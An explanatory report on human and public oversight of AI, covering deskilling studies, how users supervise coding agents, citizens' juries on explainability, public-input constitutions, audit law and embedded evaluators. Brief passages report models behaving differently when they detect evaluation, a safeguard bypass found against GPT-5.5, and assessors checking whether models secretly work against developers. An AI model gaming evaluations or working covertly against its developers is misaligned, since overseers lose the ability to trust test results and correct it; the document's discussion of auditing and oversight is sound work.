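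Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021, then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. Researchers compared the examinations done without AI before and after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Ynetnews reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

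HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, reports a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, which remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so the change appeared within a few months. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software's mark and searched less actively without it. Doctors this experienced are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like so quickly.

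The software may not be the cause. The centres assigned patients at random after it arrived, but they did not randomise the timing of examinations, so patients or workloads could have changed between autumn and winter. According to the science news service Scimex, the researchers stress that their study is observational and call for more research.

MASAI allows a rough comparison because the same 16 radiologists read mammograms with and without AI, rolling a die before each session to decide which. If working with AI had made them worse at reading without it, they should have detected fewer cancers than usual in the group without AI. They detected 5.0 per 1,000 women, in line with the clinic's usual rate of about 5. The test is weak because the radiologists still read without AI in about half of their sessions, and that practice may have protected their skills.

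### How people supervise AI agents

People who use AI agents choose how closely to watch them. Anthropic has published some of the few large sets of figures on this, from its programming agent Claude Code. In 2026, the company reported that users approve about 93% of the agent's permission requests. It also found, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%.

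Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they had moved from approving each step (human-in-the-loop) to watching and stepping in when needed (human-on-the-loop). But an interruption may mean only that the user has changed their mind or wants to add a detail. People who find agents unreliable may also stop using them before they become experienced, so the figures don't prove that practice changes how people supervise. None of these figures measures how many harmful actions users caught or missed.

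Users face no formal penalty for refusing an agent's action, but each pause delays their own work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that experienced programmers keep up by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code which passes its tests is correct. These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a problem.

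Some AI systems produce far more activity than a person could follow. The evaluation organisation METR counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files during an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Reading them at ten seconds each would take more than 190 hours.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Laws often address the risks of AI by requiring a person to supervise it. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that they do harm.

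His argument begins with the evidence that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They both defer to algorithms and override them when they shouldn't, and neither explanations nor instructions to use their own judgement reliably fix this. A rule that relies on human oversight therefore provides a false sense of security. It lets a government adopt an algorithm that would be unacceptable by itself, on the promise that a person will catch the errors. It also lets the agency that bought the algorithm and the company that built it blame the employee who approved the output when something goes wrong.

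Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision and that the planned form of oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to then review and reject the plan. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone.

The field studies support part of this. The Polish clerks fit his description well, because they were responsible for profiles that they didn't have time to change and feared they weren't free to change. Gaube and colleagues, who cite Green, call such an arrangement an illusion of human control.

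But Allegheny's hotline workers did notice wrong scores, and the Colorado trial suggests that people with discretion can make better use of a score than they would by following it. Green's claim that people can't oversee these systems is therefore too general. Some people can in some arrangements, so an agency has to find out whether its own staff can.

Others accept that overseers are unreliable and want institutions designed to account for this. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes distrusting overseers as much as the AI they oversee, for example by having several people decide together and limiting how long they serve. Mitchell and colleagues think someone still has to watch AI agents at work. Green could answer that an agency that can't oversee a system shouldn't use it for important decisions.

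His proposal is better supported than his diagnosis. The MASAI trial did roughly what he asks for by testing a particular form of oversight against the existing one and defining failure in advance. Agencies rarely test scoring tools this way.

### What the successful loops had in common

The table compares what people had to work with in each case. It leaves out the Catalan prisons and the colonoscopy study, which did not record how people responded to individual errors.

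| People in the loop | Evidence besides the AI's output | Time | Cost of disagreeing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline workers, Allegheny County | The call and the family's records | Enough to search the records | Supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Caught many scores that were too low, fewer that were too high |
| Teams in Colorado | The new allegation, records and colleagues' views | Usually under 15 minutes | None | Fewer injuries to children |
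| Clerks in Polish job centres | An interview | Little | Feared trouble with supervisors | Changed 0.58% of profiles |
| American bail judges | The hearing and the file | Often minutes | No formal penalty, but public blame for a bad release | Overrides mostly worse than the algorithm |
| Radiologists in MASAI | The images | About a minute | None, apart from an instruction to recall the top 1% | More cancers found with fewer readings |
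| Users of coding agents | The code and the agent's messages | As long as they like | Delay to their own work | Approved about 93% of requests; errors caught unknown |

Evidence that doesn't pass through the AI seems to matter most. The hotline workers could look up the history that the faulty software had dropped, and the Colorado teams had an allegation that the model never saw. A loan officer with only a score and the application form it was based on would be in a weaker position than either group.

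The overseers who did well had also learned to do the task without the AI, and could disagree without much fear. None of this is enough by itself, though. Most judges have independent evidence, long experience and complete authority, and still did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Unlike the judges, the Colorado teams discussed each case as a group and received a risk score rather than a recommendation to accept or reject. Grimon and Mills suspect that group discussion helped, but their trial didn't test how well individuals would use the score, because teams made every decision.

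The six cases differ in too many ways to establish which conditions are necessary. Only the Colorado and Swedish studies randomised the use of AI, and neither randomised the form of oversight. To find out whether requiring a supervisor's approval discourages people from correcting a model, a county would have to require approval for some high scores and not others.

The available cases may also show better oversight than is usual. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that faults like Allegheny's are common but organisations seldom admit them. The county gave researchers its data, including the wrong scores. Agencies with worse oversight have less reason to share theirs, and many would not know that their scores were wrong.

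## Putting society in the loop: juries, surveys and audits

Hotline workers in Allegheny County could correct a wrong risk score because everyone agrees that the score should reflect a family's real history, but they could not settle how many families the county should investigate. A lower threshold for investigation protects some children but subjects more harmless families to one, and people affected in different ways will disagree about where to set it. Rahwan proposed society-in-the-loop for such disagreements.

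### Why one operator isn't enough

Rahwan accepts that one supervisor can be enough where everyone shares the goal, as in food inspection. His main contrasting example is the driverless car. Suppose a manufacturer can choose between two settings, with these invented numbers of deaths per billion journeys:

| | Passengers | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Setting B | 5 | 6 | 11 |

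Neither setting is a malfunction, so a supervisor checking for malfunctions would not correct either one. The manufacturer sells to passengers, so it has a reason to prefer A. Pedestrians bear most of the harm from that choice but have no part in making it. Rahwan argues that society must agree on how to weigh conflicting values, such as security and privacy, and on which groups benefit and which are made worse off.

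He compares this with government. Citizens don't run ministries, but they can vote, answer polls, form organisations and replace the people in charge. Software that steers millions of cars or filters the news also governs part of people's lives, but they have few such ways to influence it.

Rahwan identifies three gaps, the first of which is in articulating values. Lawyers and ethicists are good at noticing when a system violates a right, but they often can't state their expectations in a form that engineers can use. For example, a programmer can't work out from "treat pedestrians fairly" which setting to choose.

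The second gap is in negotiating trade-offs. People need to measure which burdens fall on whom before they can negotiate over them. Regulators already make trade-offs when they set speed limits. A limit of zero would end road deaths, but they look for a limit that society will accept. A car's software has far more settings than a speed limit, and if it keeps learning, it may drift from the agreed trade-off.

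One method Rahwan mentions is an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben, based on John Rawls's theory of justice. Leben argues that people who didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian would choose the rule that makes the worst position as good as possible. Pedestrians are in the worst position under both settings but fare better under B, so his rule selects B even though one more person dies. A rule that minimises total deaths selects A. People therefore have to agree on a principle before a computer can apply it.

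The third gap is in verifying compliance. Engineers can't always describe what their system does in terms that ethicists and lawyers can judge, and even "fairness" has several mathematical definitions.

### Lippmann's objection

The American journalist Walter Lippmann doubted in the 1920s that the public could do much of this work. He wrote that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". Nobody can know enough about every policy; a doctor, for example, is a layperson on interest rates. Lippmann wanted the public only to check the use of power, with help from experts who disagree with one another.

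Rahwan sees a lot of merit in this, but replies that the public also shapes moral norms. Experts can estimate how many pedestrians each setting will kill, but they have no special authority over how to weigh a pedestrian's risk against a passenger's. Rahwan wants such values to influence how people measure the performance of experts and algorithms.

Facts and values are harder to separate than this reply suggests. Someone who believes that only a black box can diagnose strokes well may give up explanations for that reason alone. It therefore helps to inform people before asking for their views, as citizens' juries do.

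### What two citizens' juries chose

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing and questioning expert witnesses and received £500. The organisers selected them from 451 applicants to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment.

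The jurors had to say whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. They chose between three systems:

- System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end.
- System B was as accurate as an expert and showed which factors mattered, but not how.
- System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

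The table shows how the 36 jurors voted and how many thought it very or fairly important for the person concerned to receive an explanation.

| Use | System A | System B | System C | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

One group of jurors said of kidney transplants, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Accuracy mattered less to the jurors in recruitment, because they doubted that a job had one best candidate, and an explanation could help rejected applicants improve. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted offenders to learn what they could change.

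The jurors' reasons suggest that they favoured accuracy where they thought the model could find a right answer, and explanations where the person affected could use one. High stakes alone can't explain this pattern, since a missed stroke and a wrongful prosecution can both ruin a life. Even in health care, some jurors asked who would be responsible for a fatal misdiagnosis. That question is about accountability, which is half of explicability, and making the system more accurate wouldn't settle it.

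The organisers made up the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice. Hiring and reoffending models usually work from tables of data, where the measured accuracy gap between readable and opaque models is often small, so the jurors may have faced a trade-off that real designers can avoid. A patient waiting for a kidney was also a witness in the health care scenario, while the other scenarios had recruiters and criminal justice experts but no rejected applicant or defendant.

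The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which helped pay for the juries, used the findings in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The guidance tells organisations to consider the context. Van der Veer and colleagues also cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them to give up any accuracy for it.

### What larger surveys found

Thirty-six people can't represent a nation. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) questioned 2,475 people in the US and the UK across seven studies. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important explanations were in 20 uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 5 for parole reviews and 2 for organising pictures.

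The ratings did not differ significantly between people who read that the AI made the decision and people who read that it only advised a human. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that customers will stop wanting explanations once it puts an officer in the loop.

Further studies showed that people wanted explanations more when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, for example when there weren't enough vaccines for everyone. When 261 people considered models that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, they wanted explanations almost as much for the most accurate model as for the least accurate.

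The answers changed when people had to give up accuracy to get an explanation. Two groups, of 112 and 1,344 people, moved a slider between a "completely accurate" AI that nobody could explain and a "completely explainable" one that was not at all accurate. Both groups leaned towards accuracy, more so when stakes were high or resources scarce. But the average response was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and in the larger group the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny.

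Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more appealing to participants. They also warn of "intellectual debt", the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for relying on answers that nobody understands. Participants were most willing to rely on such answers where a hidden fault would do the most damage.

Survey respondents and jurors agreed more about health care than about other uses. The jurors had a middle option that matched human experts, and five days to learn how past hiring decisions can bias a model. Either could explain why they gave up less explicability than the survey results would predict.

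More recent polls have asked about control and regulation. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. In Britain, *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025) found that 72% of respondents would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% about two years earlier. Respondents could ask for more control or regulation without giving anything up, so these figures can't show how much accuracy people would trade for an explanation.

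### Three attempts to use public values

Visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that Rahwan helped to create, chose whom a driverless car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

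A German government commission had already said in 2017 that cars must not choose between people by age. The popular preference clashed with this official rule, and counting more decisions could not show which should take precedence. Other researchers used the answers of 1.3 million visitors to build a program that predicts how each would vote in a new dilemma and combines the predicted votes. They presented it as a proof of concept, not for use in cars.

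In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained a model on principles drawn from the public. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, proposed principles and voted on them through the online platform Polis. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a public constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half.

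They then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, but the publicly guided model showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, that the model should be accessible to people with disabilities, to Claude 3's constitution.

In August 2025, OpenAI tried another method, asking more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contested questions and give their reasons. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and used the disagreements to propose changes. OpenAI adopted some of the changes and declined others, including one that would have let models write political content tailored to particular people.

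### Who counts, how to count and who decides

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and most were young, male and college-educated. The other exercises recruited more carefully but still left people out. For example, the public constitution came only from Americans, though Claude has users all over the world. Defenders can reply that without such exercises the rules are written by a few employees, who represent the public even less.

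Careful sampling also can't ensure that the people with the most to lose have a say. A representative jury of 18 will probably include nobody who needs a kidney transplant. The British organisers partly solved this by calling a patient as a witness, and they could have done the same with a defendant.

The result can also depend on how the organisers count the votes. In the criminal justice vote, System A came first with 15 votes, ahead of B with 13 and C with 8. But A gives a full explanation, C gives none and B falls in between, so B may have been the second choice of jurors who voted for A or C. If all of them ranked B second, it would have beaten A by 21 votes to 15 and C by 28 to 8 in direct contests.

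Organisers can publish their counting rule before anyone votes, which at least stops them from choosing a rule after seeing the votes to get the answer they want. Polis can be used to look for statements that different opinion groups all support, so that a majority can't just outvote a minority. This works well for finding common ground but helps less when interests conflict, as those of passengers and pedestrians do.

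The company's power over the process is a harder problem. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. A developer is responsible for the harm its model does and must sometimes refuse what people ask for. That is a fair reason to give the company a veto, but not to let it run the whole exercise. In the British juries, a social enterprise managed the process and an independent panel of three checked the materials for bias.

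### Judging a system by its behaviour

After people have agreed on a standard, someone has to check whether the system meets it. Rahwan thinks that reading source code is of little use, because discrimination often arises only when an algorithm meets real data. He wants auditors to judge algorithms by their behavior, as people judge one another without inspecting brains. An auditor could send a recruitment system made-up applications that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Rahwan also cites Latanya Sweeney, who found, without needing the code, that searching the web for names common among African Americans brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record.

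Looking inside a model can still be quicker, as it was for finding the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma. Rahwan concedes that understandable explanations would help auditors.

Rahwan also warns that a system may behave differently under test. Some car makers fitted "defeat devices", which let a vehicle pass its emissions test but weakened its emissions controls on the road. A driverless car might detect that a simulation contains far too many moral dilemmas to be real, and drive more carefully until it ends. He concludes that auditors must keep checking systems in ordinary use.

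Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that language models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. Tests also cover only some situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings tested.

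### Illinois's audit law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can restrict access to its own premises and forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. The attorney general is also entitled only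 to a redacted version.

Latham & Watkins (2026) put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is only 0.6% of a year's revenue.

The auditor checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and followed it. The developer writes the plan and sets its own thresholds for danger, but elected lawmakers decided which risks count. These are incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the law would not cover a model that unfairly refused thousands of loans.

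The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, but the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards exist. The bill's House sponsor answered that specialist firms and large accounting companies could do the work. They may be able to, but two competent firms could still reach different verdicts on the same developer.

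### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have let outsiders examine their models for years, but on the developers' terms. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested a model for misuse, under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

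In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the developer. Whether Illinois would accept such an auditor may depend on what counts as a financial interest.

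The companies and evaluators then argued about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that it now let evaluators it had previously worked with decide what to publish, but reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information and did not seek to approve whole reports.

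OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the main terms as thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
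| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may receive source code, training data and monitoring records. They would see much more than an auditor who studies only outward behaviour, but less than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four firms seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's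 internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms let OpenAI keep a fact hidden, although readers can learn that something is missing.

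thezvi welcomes the assessments but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Illinois's auditors will have to check something close to this from 2028.

More access won't help evaluators who lack the time to use it. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Outside evaluators can therefore have the same problem as a loan officer with too many files.

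### Which parts of the loop exist

People now have workable ways to state their values. The British juries influenced official guidance, and Anthropic showed that engineers can train a model on principles the public wrote. Verification has also begun, but it is voluntary until the Illinois audits start, and it focuses on a few large developers and the most serious risks.

Negotiation is the least developed part. Legislatures can impose a bargain between groups that bear different burdens, but none of the juries, surveys or company exercises produced one that a developer had to follow. The other two parts also remain separate, because neither the auditors in Illinois nor the assessors at OpenAI will check a model against a trade-off that the public chose. The auditors will check whether developers follow their own plans, and the assessors will test for misbehaviour.

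A bank could combine these methods on a small scale by asking a panel of borrowers and depositors how many reliable applicants the bank may refuse for each default it avoids, and agreeing in advance to be bound by the answer. An outside auditor could then test the model against that number every year, using past loans and made-up applications. The auditor would have to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid, unless the bank lent to a small random sample of them to find out.
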